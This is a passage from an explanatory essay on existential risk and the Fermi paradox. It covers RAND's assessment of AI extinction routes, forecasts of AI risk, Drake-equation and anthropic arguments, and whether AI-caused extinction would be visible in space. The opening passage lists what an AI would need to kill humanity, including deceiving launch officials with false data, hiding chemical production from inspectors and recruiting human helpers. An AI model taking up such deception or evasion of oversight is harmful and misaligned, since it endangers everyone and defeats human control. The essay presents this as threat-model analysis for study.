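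The researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. The nine nuclear powers have more than 12,000 warheads, too few to make all the world's farmland radioactive. Even if an AI aimed them at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. To start such a war, an AI would need a formal role in launch decisions, unauthorised control of the weapons or the ability to deceive the people in charge. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), that deception might involve propaganda or false technical data.

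Vermeer and his colleagues could not decide whether engineered pathogens were a likely route to extinction, but could not rule them out. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. They thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected. However, some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would have to find and kill them too. It would need capable robots or human helpers to do this, and to make and release the pathogens. As people died, the power stations and data centres that AI depends on would probably shut down.

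Heating the planet came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tons of them, less than the weight of plastic that people make each year, could leave nowhere for humans to live. Carbon dioxide would not, because people could move towards the poles. An AI would have to organise production of these gases and hide it from inspectors. The researchers called this a true extinction threat, though they were unsure what AI would add to it.

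In all three cases, they concluded, an AI would need four things:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control over important physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep running without people

The team also considered combined attacks. If an AI fired nuclear weapons at the survivors of a pandemic, the pathogen would not need to be so lethal. A small surviving population might also die out in the next natural disaster.

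The RAND researchers firmly rejected only the nuclear route to extinction, so their findings are only partly reassuring. But they make a good case that extinction would take a long, deliberate campaign, and Vermeer argues against halting AI development to avoid such an uncertain danger. He favours safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics.

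### When the adversary is more capable than the analyst

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns about threats to human survival, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that three researchers cannot list the options of something much more intelligent than themselves. RAND gave no reason why a future AI would use only nuclear weapons, disease and heat.

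A failed search for a route to extinction is more reassuring if the search was likely to find any route that existed. Suppose we initially estimate a 50 per cent chance that a workable route exists. If the researchers had a 95 per cent chance of finding such a route if it existed, their failure should lower our estimate to about 5 per cent. If they had only a 20 per cent chance, perhaps because the route depends on undiscovered science, our estimate should fall only to 44 per cent.

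This reply weakens RAND's reassurance, but it cannot show that a route exists. One commenter pointed out that even a superintelligence would have limited tools, and asked the critics to name a strategy that RAND had missed. Intelligence would not make existing warheads produce more ash, so the conclusion about nuclear war is fairly secure. The obstacles to a pandemic killing everyone are more practical, such as finding isolated communities, and a very capable AI might overcome them.

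The Observatory also argued that an AI would not need to kill many people to take control. In 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the country surrendered. An AI that gained control of the world could then cause extinction slowly, by whatever method it chose.

But Germany already had an army in the Netherlands, and an AI would need some equivalent. It might also not want to kill people who no longer threatened it. RAND chose to study only extinction, so this argument does not refute its findings. Those findings still offer limited comfort, because extinction is not the only kind of existential catastrophe.

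### Ord's estimates and the 2022 tournament

Ord also estimated the risk over the same hundred years at 1 in 10 from misaligned AI, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, and about 1 in 6 from all causes combined. He gave these figures as his own judgements.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to Williams, who wrote up the results on biological risk with the institute, 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists took part. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting events, usually no more than about two years ahead. The specialists worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general.

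Participants first made their own forecasts, and the organisers encouraged them to write down their reasons. Participants then joined teams, discussed their differences and tried to change each other's minds. The organisers offered bonuses to people who both gave persuasive reasons and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast. They did not allow discussion of how likely disease was to cause extinction, because it might have produced dangerous ideas. Participants instead gave their estimates of that risk in separate surveys before and after the tournament.

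The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world population to below 5,000. With eight billion people alive, that means killing all but about one in 1.6 million. It defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The table gives the median forecasts alongside Ord's estimates. For each cause, the specialists are those who worked on that subject.

| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Specialists: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 |
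|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% | 2.1% |
| Disease | 3.3% (engineered only) | 1% | 0.012% | 1.8% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% | 4% |
| All causes | 17% | 6% | 1% | 9% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than disease or AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was the most likely of the three to kill nearly everyone. Their median estimate for catastrophe was about 150 times their estimate for extinction for disease, 54 times for nuclear war and only six times for AI. These ratios are rough because they compare medians from separate questions, but they suggest that the forecasters broadly shared the sceptics' view that most disasters leave survivors. They seem to have thought this much less true of AI.

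Even on Ord's estimates, these dangers would not be a late filter if they lasted only one century, because five civilisations in six would survive. If the same risk continued for a hundred centuries, about one in 80 million would survive. People who believe in a time of perils expect the risk to fall long before then.

### Why the two groups did not agree

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views. The format may partly explain this. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies from mostly anonymous teammates and forgetting the subject in the meantime. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

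The specialists may also have been unusually worried to begin with. The institute recruited some of them through organisations that work on existential risk. About 42 per cent of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated preventing human extinction as a priority, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. About half of the specialists dropped out, and only seven biological specialists completed the final survey. Their median of 1 per cent is therefore weak evidence of what biologists in general think.

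It is also unclear whether either group could judge such small probabilities well. In a separate survey, the institute found that members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. The examples given with the question may explain some of this difference. An employee of the institute expected the effect to be weaker among tournament participants, many of whom had already formed considered views. But even an effect a thousand times weaker would change an estimate by a factor of a thousand.

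### Newer surveys and estimates

More recent figures have not settled the disagreement. *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper that economists first released in 2025, reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent as of March 2026. The paper attributes about three percentage points of that to AI, which is close to the estimate from the tournament's AI specialists.

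*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares AI researchers with the audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers gave a median probability of 5 per cent that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The mean was 16 per cent because some gave very high answers. The audience, asked a similar question before the event, gave a mean of 50.5 per cent, but people who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

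Individual researchers differ even more. Scribner (2026) collected several estimates in *Here's how AI could kill us all* after researchers at Anthropic warned publicly about extinction in September 2026. Klainerman (2026) lists others in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, and The Jerusalem Post reports Neel Nanda's view in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

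| Person | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | Below 0.01% | Existential catastrophe from AI |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | "Doom", which people define differently |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | Human extinction, with no date given |
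| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Reportedly 70% | Human extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom" |

Hinton himself said that anybody who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Some people give no number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

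Another survey, by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, asked experts about catastrophic harm from AI between 2025 and 2030. Scribner reports average estimates of about 21 per cent for harm from cyberattacks and weapons, but such harm could fall far short of extinction. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI, though someone could want that while thinking extinction very unlikely.

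*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many AI experts surveyed knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. The experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Low estimates of the risk might therefore come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, so the survey cannot show whether the worry or the reading came first.

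### How well forecasters have predicted AI

The tournament's participants underestimated near-term AI progress on at least one important question. Superforecasters gave about a 2 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave about 9 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

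Many later forecasts also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd's own forecasts were more optimistic than most, but two of the five he made for a forecasting panel were still much too low.

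| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
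| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Some forecasters instead overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI advancing from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as in their scenario, and later raised this figure to about 75 per cent. Todd still considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts.

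### From capabilities to extinction

These results are a good reason to distrust superforecasters who expect AI to advance slowly. They are much less informative about whether AI will kill everyone. For that to happen, people must build a sufficiently powerful AI, it must have some reason to kill everyone, and it must succeed. Forecasts of test scores bear mainly on the first step.

Suppose a superforecaster thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2100, and a 0.76 per cent chance that it would then cause extinction. Multiplying these gives the tournament's median of 0.38 per cent. If superintelligence were certain, the estimate would only double, to 0.76 per cent, which is still a quarter of the AI specialists' figure and far below Ord's. Faster progress could also make each system more dangerous by leaving less time for safety research, but we cannot tell by how much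 from a record of predicting test scores.

Todd notes that most forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do, but correctly expected no large effect on total output or employment by now. So even AI's economic effects have not followed directly from its abilities, and extinction is much further removed from test scores than employment is.

Short-term results may not show whether the people most worried about AI or those least worried are right. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quoted its finding that the two groups largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators. Another commenter noted that some forecasters with especially strong records gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, though the sample was very small.

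If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, that will be only weak evidence for one forecast over the other, because the specialists gave that outcome a 97 per cent chance and the superforecasters gave it 99.6 per cent.

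## The view that the silence needs no self-destruction

If forecasts of human extinction are unreliable, the silent sky may not be a better guide, because it has several possible explanations. Everyone who reached our stage may have died, but technological civilisations may also hardly ever arise. Those that exist may be too far away for their light to have reached us, or may send out detectable signals for only a short time. In those cases, the silence is weak evidence about our own fate.

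### Replacing single guesses with ranges

People who use the Drake equation usually choose one number for each factor and multiply them. The result is an average, which can be high even when there is a large chance that the true number is zero. Suppose a galaxy has a billion planets that suit life, and we cannot tell whether life starts on one in a thousand of them or one in a trillion trillion. If both are equally likely, the average number of living planets is 500,000, yet there is a 50 per cent chance that the galaxy has practically none.

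Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that this mistake creates most of the paradox. Their example has nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2. If we use the midpoint of 0.1 for all nine, one star in a billion has a civilisation, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars has about 100. The chance that such a galaxy is empty is about 4 in 10^44. But if we repeatedly draw each factor at random from its range, 21 per cent of the galaxies are empty. The average is still 100, but a few small factors are enough to leave a galaxy empty.

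They then analysed the real equation in two ways. First they collected published estimates of each factor and combined them at random. Then they chose their own ranges, with by far the widest for the origin of life. They centred that range on a generous rate of one origin per habitable planet and extended it tens of orders of magnitude in both directions, because nobody knows how chemicals first became something that could copy itself and evolve.

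| Method | Chance that we are alone in the galaxy | Chance that we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimates, combined at random | 30% | 10% |
| Sandberg and colleagues' own ranges | 52% | 38% |
| The same ranges, after allowing for the silence | 53–99.6% | 39–85% |

The last row depends on what kind of silence we mean. Finding no signals from a thousand stars barely changes the figures, because we would probably find none even if the galaxy held thousands of civilisations. But if we assume that civilisations would settle our part of the galaxy, the fact that none has done so changes the figures a great deal.

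The silence is also evidence that some factor is smaller than optimists think, and it most changes the estimate of whichever factor was most uncertain to begin with. In these calculations, accounting for the silence cuts the median estimate for the fraction of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, but the median lifetime, L, by a factor of about two at most. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct.

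That conclusion depends partly on the ranges they chose. They assumed that at least one intelligent species in a hundred becomes detectable and that L is at least a century, which largely excludes a late filter that stops all but one civilisation in a trillion. They acknowledge that the result could change if the fraction that becomes detectable were radically uncertain, or if we knew the earlier factors to within about seven orders of magnitude.

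We know of one civilisation, our own. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, argue that this should count against any theory on which the observable universe would probably contain no civilisations. They discard every combination of factors that gives less than a 5 per cent chance of at least one civilisation. In their version of the calculation, this lowers the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 26 to 2.4 per cent, and in the galaxy from 48 to 32 per cent.

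Many researchers reject Baak and Snoek's premise. Anyone who asks how likely our existence was must already exist, so our existence may not be evidence of how likely it was. Baak and Snoek reply that if a coin has landed heads many times in a row, we should suspect that it has two heads, even though the tosses are over, but they accept that this is open to dispute. Even by their figures, there is almost a one-in-three chance that we are alone in the galaxy, in which case there was never anyone nearby to hear from.

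### Hard steps in the past

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter gave a reason to think that intelligence, and not only life, is rare. Humans appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's life of ten billion years, but Carter saw no reason why the time intelligence takes to evolve should be close to the lifetime of a star. If it usually took much less time, we should have appeared when Earth was much younger. If it usually takes far longer, intelligence never evolves on nearly all planets, and on the few where it does, it tends to appear late. Carter concluded that the second case is the true one and that Earth is one of those few planets.

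In Carter's model, a hard step is one that would on average take much longer than the time available. The chance of completing n such steps within a time T is proportional to T^n. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is therefore 64 times as likely to complete them all. On planets that succeed, the steps are on average evenly spaced, with a similar gap between the last step and the end of habitability.

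Earth has about 1.1 billion years left of a habitable span of about 5.4 billion, which suggests around four hard steps. But the start of life within about 400 million years suggests twelve or more. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses six as a cautious middle estimate.

This spacing does not depend on how hard the steps are. A step that would take 100 billion years on average leaves the same pattern as one that would take a trillion trillion years. Earth's history could therefore show that hard steps exist, but not that they are hard enough to make up the whole Great Filter.

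Other explanations fit the same history. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) examines the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. They are about 840 million years apart on average and fairly evenly spaced, as Carter's model predicts. The paper proposes instead that each stage had to wait until the planet's surface could support it. Humans would then have appeared late because the right conditions developed late, and each step might have been likely once those conditions existed.

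A step that seems to have happened only once may have happened several times, in lineages that later died out. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the existence of hard steps. But if they are right, much less of the filter lies behind us, and either more of it lies ahead or the whole filter is smaller than Hanson supposed.

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, reduce the list to two steps, the genetic code and symbolic language, which are similar to Carter's original suggestions. They argue that in both cases a code and something able to interpret it had to develop together. Genes carry instructions for making proteins, but a cell needs molecular machinery to read them, and the instructions for making that machinery are also in the genes. Half-finished instructions are of little use without the machinery, and half-finished machinery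 is of little use without the instructions. Similarly, a new word is useless until somebody else understands it. Life that missed these steps might remain stable for billions of years without ever developing a technological society.

They call this a conjecture. It gives a reason why the two steps might be difficult, but no way to tell whether they happen on one planet in a thousand or one in a trillion trillion. It would also weaken Hanson's warning about life on Mars, because if symbolic language is the hard step, finding bacteria or even animals on many planets would give us no more reason to fear for our own future.

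### Civilisations that have not reached us yet

Hanson and colleagues also use hard steps to argue that humanity has appeared surprisingly early. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, some about two thousand times longer. If the chance of intelligent life grows as T^n, most of it should arise on planets that stay habitable far longer than Earth. By their calculation, over 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

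Their explanation is that civilisations like ours can arise only before a deadline. "Loud" civilisations expand quickly, visibly change the regions they occupy and prevent others like us from arising there. Once they have filled the universe, no empty regions remain, so any civilisation that finds itself in one must have appeared early.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that loud civilisations, which expand and visibly change the space they occupy, already control 40 to 50 per cent of the volume of the universe, and that our descendants could meet them in 200 million to two billion years. If they expand at close to the speed of light, we would not see them yet, because the light from their territory would reach us only shortly before they did. Expansion at less than about a third of the speed of light is hard to reconcile with the silence, because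 we should then see large occupied regions in the sky.

No civilisation has to destroy itself in this model, but the more civilisations stay quiet, the lower each one's chance of becoming loud must be. To expect that even one other civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy, we must put that chance below about 1 in 10,000. To expect that one is active now, we must put it below 1 in 10 million, even if quiet civilisations last a million years. Odds that low would be bad news for us too, so people who are optimistic about humanity's future should hope that the galaxy is otherwise empty.

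The argument from earliness fails if hard steps do not exist, or if planets around small, long-lived stars cannot support advanced life. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) therefore uses a simpler model without hard steps. It has three inputs: how often a galaxy produces something that spreads and makes other regions uninhabitable, how fast it spreads, and when the first one could start. If it spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, half the universe would be full by now even if only one galaxy in a million had produced such a spreader. At close to the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough.

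Expansion of this kind must therefore be extraordinarily rare, whatever the history of life on Earth. But Kipping's model measures the size of the filter, not its position. Expansion would be equally rare if life hardly ever started or if civilisations were common and nearly all of them failed.

### Signals that we could easily miss

The lack of radio signals is easier to explain than the absence of expansion. Mills and colleagues note that most people who search for signals are not puzzled to have found none, because they have searched so little of the sky.

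Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, estimated the chance that we would have received a signal in the roughly 65 years we have been able to detect one. In their model, planets shift at random, forwards or backwards, between having no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a civilisation that can communicate between stars. We can detect only signals that arrive while we are listening and come from within a limited distance, generously a few hundred light-years. Over a wide range of assumptions, the median chance of contact was under 42 per cent. It was under 6 per cent if other planets typically take as long as Earth did, about 4.5 billion years, to produce a communicating civilisation.

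Garrett, who argued in 2024 that AI destroys most civilisations, has since offered an explanation in which they can survive. Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, suggests that technology may advance so quickly that a civilisation soon stops producing anything we know how to detect. If technology grows exponentially, the time for which we can detect a civilisation is:

τ = (1/α) × ln(Kmax/Kmin)

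Here α is the growth rate, Kmin is the lowest level of technology we could detect from afar, and Kmax is the level beyond which a civilisation uses methods we don't know how to look for. Garrett assumes that Kmax is a million times Kmin. Growing a millionfold takes about 20 doublings, so the detectable period lasts about 20 times as long as technology takes to double.

| Time in which technology doubles | Garrett's comparison | Detectable period |
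|---|---|---|
| 100 years | Before industrialisation | About 2,000 years |
| 25 years | Late 20th century | About 500 years |
| 5 years | Early AI era | About 100 years |
| 1 year or less | Growth driven by superintelligence | 20 years or less |

The detectable period depends much less on the assumed factor of a million than on the growth rate. A factor of a trillion would only double the period.

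Earth may already be going through this change. From about 1930 to 1990, a few powerful transmitters dominated our radio emissions. Since then we have moved towards huge numbers of weak digital devices, whose combined signal is spread over many frequencies. Most searches still look for signals of the earlier type.

Garrett acknowledges that growth may slow as it meets physical limits, and that beacons or enormous structures could outlast the technology that built them. The waste heat von Hoerner described is a more serious problem, because even very strange technology would produce it. Garrett recommends searching for it. His formula therefore explains the absence of radio signals much better than the absence of large engineering works or visible expansion.

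It also gives another reason why a short L need not mean an early death.

Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, nevertheless derive a limit on lifetimes from the silence. They suppose that the galaxy has a million Earth-like planets, that each can support life for five billion years, and that a fraction f of them produce one technological civilisation each. The number of civilisations at any one time is then:

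N = 1,000,000 × f × L / 5,000,000,000

If every such planet produces a civilisation, f is 1 and N is L divided by 5,000. Civilisations must then last no longer than about 5,000 years on average for there to be no more than one at a time. If only one planet in a thousand produces a civilisation, the limit rises to five million years. The short lifetime follows from assuming that intelligent life is common, and Sandberg and colleagues think nobody has grounds to assume that with confidence.

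Rahvar and Rouhani stress that 5,000 years is an upper limit under optimistic assumptions, not a prediction. They also point out that two civilisations in the galaxy at the same time might need about 100,000 years to find each other. Lifetimes of 5,000 to 100,000 years are therefore also consistent with the silence, even if intelligent life is common.

### Grace's argument for a late filter

So far, the case for an early filter has been at least as good as the case for a late one. Katja Grace argued in *SIA doomsday* (2010) that this comparison leaves out crucial evidence, which is that we exist at this stage. SIA is the self-indication assumption, a rule that favours hypotheses on which more observers like oneself exist.

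Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and creates two people if it lands heads, but only one if it lands tails. You know this, and you know that you are one of the people created. The self-indication assumption implies that you should think heads twice as likely as tails, because heads creates twice as many people you might be. Many philosophers think you should still regard heads and tails as equally likely.

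Now compare two hypotheses about the Great Filter:

| | A: early filter | B: late filter |
|---|---|---|
| Planets that reach our stage | 1 in 10^20 | 1 in 100 |
| Civilisations at our stage that go on to expand | 1 in 2 | 5 in 10^19 |
| Planets that produce an expanding civilisation | 5 in 10^21 | 5 in 10^21 |

Expanding civilisations are equally rare under both hypotheses, so astronomers could not use the silence to choose between them. But B gives 10^18 times as many civilisations at our stage, so the self-indication assumption multiplies the odds of B over A by 10^18. Someone who began a trillion times more confident in A than in B would end up a million times more confident in B than in A. That person would then put our chance of expanding at almost zero instead of one in two.

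Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, give a general version of this result. Let q be the chance that a civilisation at our stage goes on to expand across the universe, and let P(q) be how probable we thought each value of q was before applying the assumption. The assumption changes these probabilities as follows, after rescaling so that they add up to one:

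P(q) → P(q)/q

If we had thought q equally likely to be one in two or one in a thousand, we should now favour the lower figure by 500 to one. Extinction could make q low, but so could civilisations choosing not to expand. If expansion requires a civilisation to pass several independent tests, such as surviving engineered disease, surviving AI and then deciding to leave, the same shift towards lower odds applies to each test that every civilisation faces, so we should become more pessimistic about all of them.

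Our estimate of q would return to what it was before if, and only if, humanity began to expand across the universe. A thorough search of the sky that found nobody would not restore it.

Olson and Ord also found an unusual way to test the argument. Slow expansion leaves more empty space in which civilisations like ours can arise, so the self-indication assumption favours low speeds as well. If we had thought the fastest practical spacecraft were equally likely to reach a tenth or nine-tenths of the speed of light, we should now be 99.9 per cent sure of the lower figure. If engineers find that much faster craft are practical, this prediction will be wrong, and the prediction of greater danger to humanity will become less credible.

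The result depends on which quantities we allow to vary. Kipping applies the self-indication assumption to a model in which a fixed share of civilisations start to expand. The assumption then favours a universe that is about 63 per cent full, because that best balances producing many civilisations and leaving room for them. It cannot favour a lower chance of survival, because the model holds that chance constant. Grace's conclusion requires us to have already taken an extremely severe late filter seriously. If we had initially thought A more than 10^18 times as likely as B, A would still be more likely.

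### Objections and rival rules

The best-known objection to the self-indication assumption is a thought experiment by Bostrom. Physicists have two candidate theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They plan a simple experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. The philosopher seems absurdly overconfident, yet is only following the assumption. Grace's argument has the same form, with a factor of 10^18 instead of a trillion.

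The assumption also supports stranger hypotheses than a late filter. If advanced civilisations could run huge numbers of computer simulations of people like us, the assumption would make us nearly certain that we are simulated. The sky we see would then be poor evidence about real stars, which would make Grace's argument much weaker.

Other critics accept the assumption but question the steps that follow. *SIA won't doom you*, an essay by an early supporter of the argument, objects that arguments about the filter depend on time and that we know roughly how old our galaxy is. But if civilisations arise at the same times under A and B, counting only those that appear in a galaxy as old as ours reduces both totals by the same proportion, so the factor of 10^18 remains. Olson and Ord included our date in their calculation and still found that the risk increased. Another critical essay, *Is the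 SIA doomsday argument wrong?*, now opens with its author's retraction. The assumption is more open to challenge than Grace's use of it.

Its main rival is the self-sampling assumption, under which we should reason as if we were randomly chosen from all the observers who actually exist in some group, called the reference class. In the coin example, this assumption leaves heads and tails equally likely, because you would be among the people created either way.

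This rival's implications for late filters depend on the reference class. If the class contains only people at our stage, the rule favours neither A nor B. But suppose it also includes everyone who lives after a civilisation expands, and that each civilisation has 10^11 people before expansion and 10^30 afterwards. Under A, only about two people in 10^19 live at our stage. Under B, about one in six does, because so many civilisations never expand. Our position would be far more typical under B, so the rule favours B by a factor of nearly 10^18, almost as strongly as the self-indication assumption does.

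In her thesis, which she summarised in *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, Grace considered a third rule, called full non-indexical conditioning. It favours hypotheses that make it likely that someone somewhere has exactly your experiences. Baak and Snoek's treatment of the Drake equation amounts to a fourth rule, which depends only on whether a hypothesis makes at least one civilisation likely.

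| Rule | Which hypothesis it favours |
|---|---|
| Self-indication | B, by 10^18 |
| Self-sampling among people at our stage | Neither |
| Self-sampling among people before and after expansion | B, by nearly 10^18 in the example |
| Full non-indexical conditioning | Usually B, but neither if the universe is so large that someone with your experiences surely exists |
| Baak and Snoek's rule | Neither, because even A predicts several civilisations in the observable universe |

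Grace argued that we need not choose between the first three rules, because all of them tend to make large late filters more likely than we would otherwise think. The table only partly supports this, because self-sampling can leave the odds unchanged.

*Noonday argument* contends that self-sampling counts against any theory in proportion to the number of distinguishable observers the theory contains. Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning would lead each of us to believe that nobody else exists. Kipping notes that there is still no definitive theory of how to reason about these questions.

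Grace's argument matters even to people who are unsure about the rules. Someone who gave the self-indication assumption only a 10 per cent chance of being correct, and who would otherwise be sure that the filter was early, might still put the chance of a late filter at about 10 per cent. That is much higher than the silence alone would justify.

The argument also raises the probability only of dangers that stop civilisations like ours from becoming visible, because A and B both have to fit the same empty sky. A commenter on Grace's summary concluded that the argument should make us worry less about AI relative to other existential risks. That follows only if an AI that destroyed its makers would then do something astronomers could see.

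## Would an AI that destroyed its makers be visible in space?

An AI able to defeat a whole civilisation could probably also build spacecraft. If such AIs had often destroyed their makers, some should by now have reached Earth or spread far enough for astronomers to notice them. This is the main objection to the idea that AI explains why we have found no sign of alien civilisations.

### The objection and what follows from it

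Hanson made this point in 2010, crediting Grace, and later repeated it in a single bracketed sentence. Lewis built an essay on that sentence, first posted on the discussion site LessWrong in 2012 as *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* and later published as *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015). Lewis argues that a hostile AI can't be the Great Filter because it is itself a kind of expanding life.

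It is therefore hard to believe both that the filter lies ahead of us and that AI is the main danger ahead. Suppose we give even odds to the filter being early or late and, independently, to whether AI usually destroys its makers and then expands. Each of the four combinations then has a 25 per cent chance. The silence rules out a late filter combined with AI that usually destroys its makers and expands, so the other three combinations now have a one-in-three chance each. The probability of an early filter rises from 50 to 67 per cent, and the probability that AI usually destroys its makers and expands falls from 50 to 33 per cent.

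Someone who is 90 per cent sure that AI usually takes over should, after taking the silence into account, be 91 per cent sure that the filter is early and still 82 per cent sure about AI. The more we expect this kind of AI, the more confident the silence should make us that few civilisations get as far as building it. This reasoning doesn't require AI to take over every time. If one civilisation in ten ended with an AI that astronomers could see, and seven civilisations within view had reached our stage, we would have a better than even chance of seeing at least one such AI.

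In 2010 Hanson used the same reasoning to work out which dangers could form a late filter. He went through Bostrom's survey of existential risks and removed hostile AI, fast-spreading nanotechnology and descendants whose values drift away from ours, since all of these could still fill the sky with visible activity. That left six candidates:

- engineered pandemics
- nuclear war
- sudden and extreme climate change
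- nanotechnology that spreads only slowly
- totalitarian rule that ends growth
- hostile aliens

Hanson thought all six looked unlikely. He concluded that either the whole filter was in the past, or one of these dangers (or something missing from the list) was far worse than it seemed. He still considered the first possibility more likely. He also recommended building refuges, partly because a disease, unlike a hostile AI, does not search for survivors.

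People who fear AI have mostly accepted the objection. In a comment on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, Yudkowsky wrote that hostile AI "exacerbates, and certainly does not explain" the puzzle, and that his colleagues at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) had always thought so. AI makes the puzzle worse because machines need no air or food and can survive journeys of thousands of years, which removes some of the usual reasons for a civilisation to stay at home. Another commenter called the idea of AI as the filter absurd and asked whether any writer had ever seriously proposed it, which Garrett did 12 years later.

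Stuart Armstrong's 2014 post *The Great Filter is early or AI is hard* argues that any AI, friendly or hostile, could colonise the universe, so the filter must come before a civilisation builds one. If AI is easy to build, a species at our stage is close to building it and must already have passed the filter. Otherwise, AI must be very hard to build, which was easier to believe in 2014 than it is now.

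A commenter raised a third possibility, that species tend to die just before they develop AI. Another doubted this, because different civilisations would discover technologies in different orders. Engineered disease might be the cause, since the computers that make AI possible also help biologists to read and design genes, but it would have to destroy nearly every civilisation before that civilisation developed AI.

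All this assumes that machines can travel between the stars. Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to launch probes towards every galaxy within reach. One critic replied that this equals about 15 billion years of humanity's present energy use, and that the probes would have to survive for millions of years in space. If such travel is impossible, the objection is much weaker, but then we don't need AI to explain why nobody has arrived.

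### How rare the exceptions would have to be

If AI destroying its makers explains why we detect no other civilisations, there must also be a reason we don't see the machines, and it must apply to almost all of them. In Kipping's model, one expansion per million galaxies at a tenth of the speed of light would have filled half the universe by now, and one per 100,000 would have filled 99.9 per cent of it.

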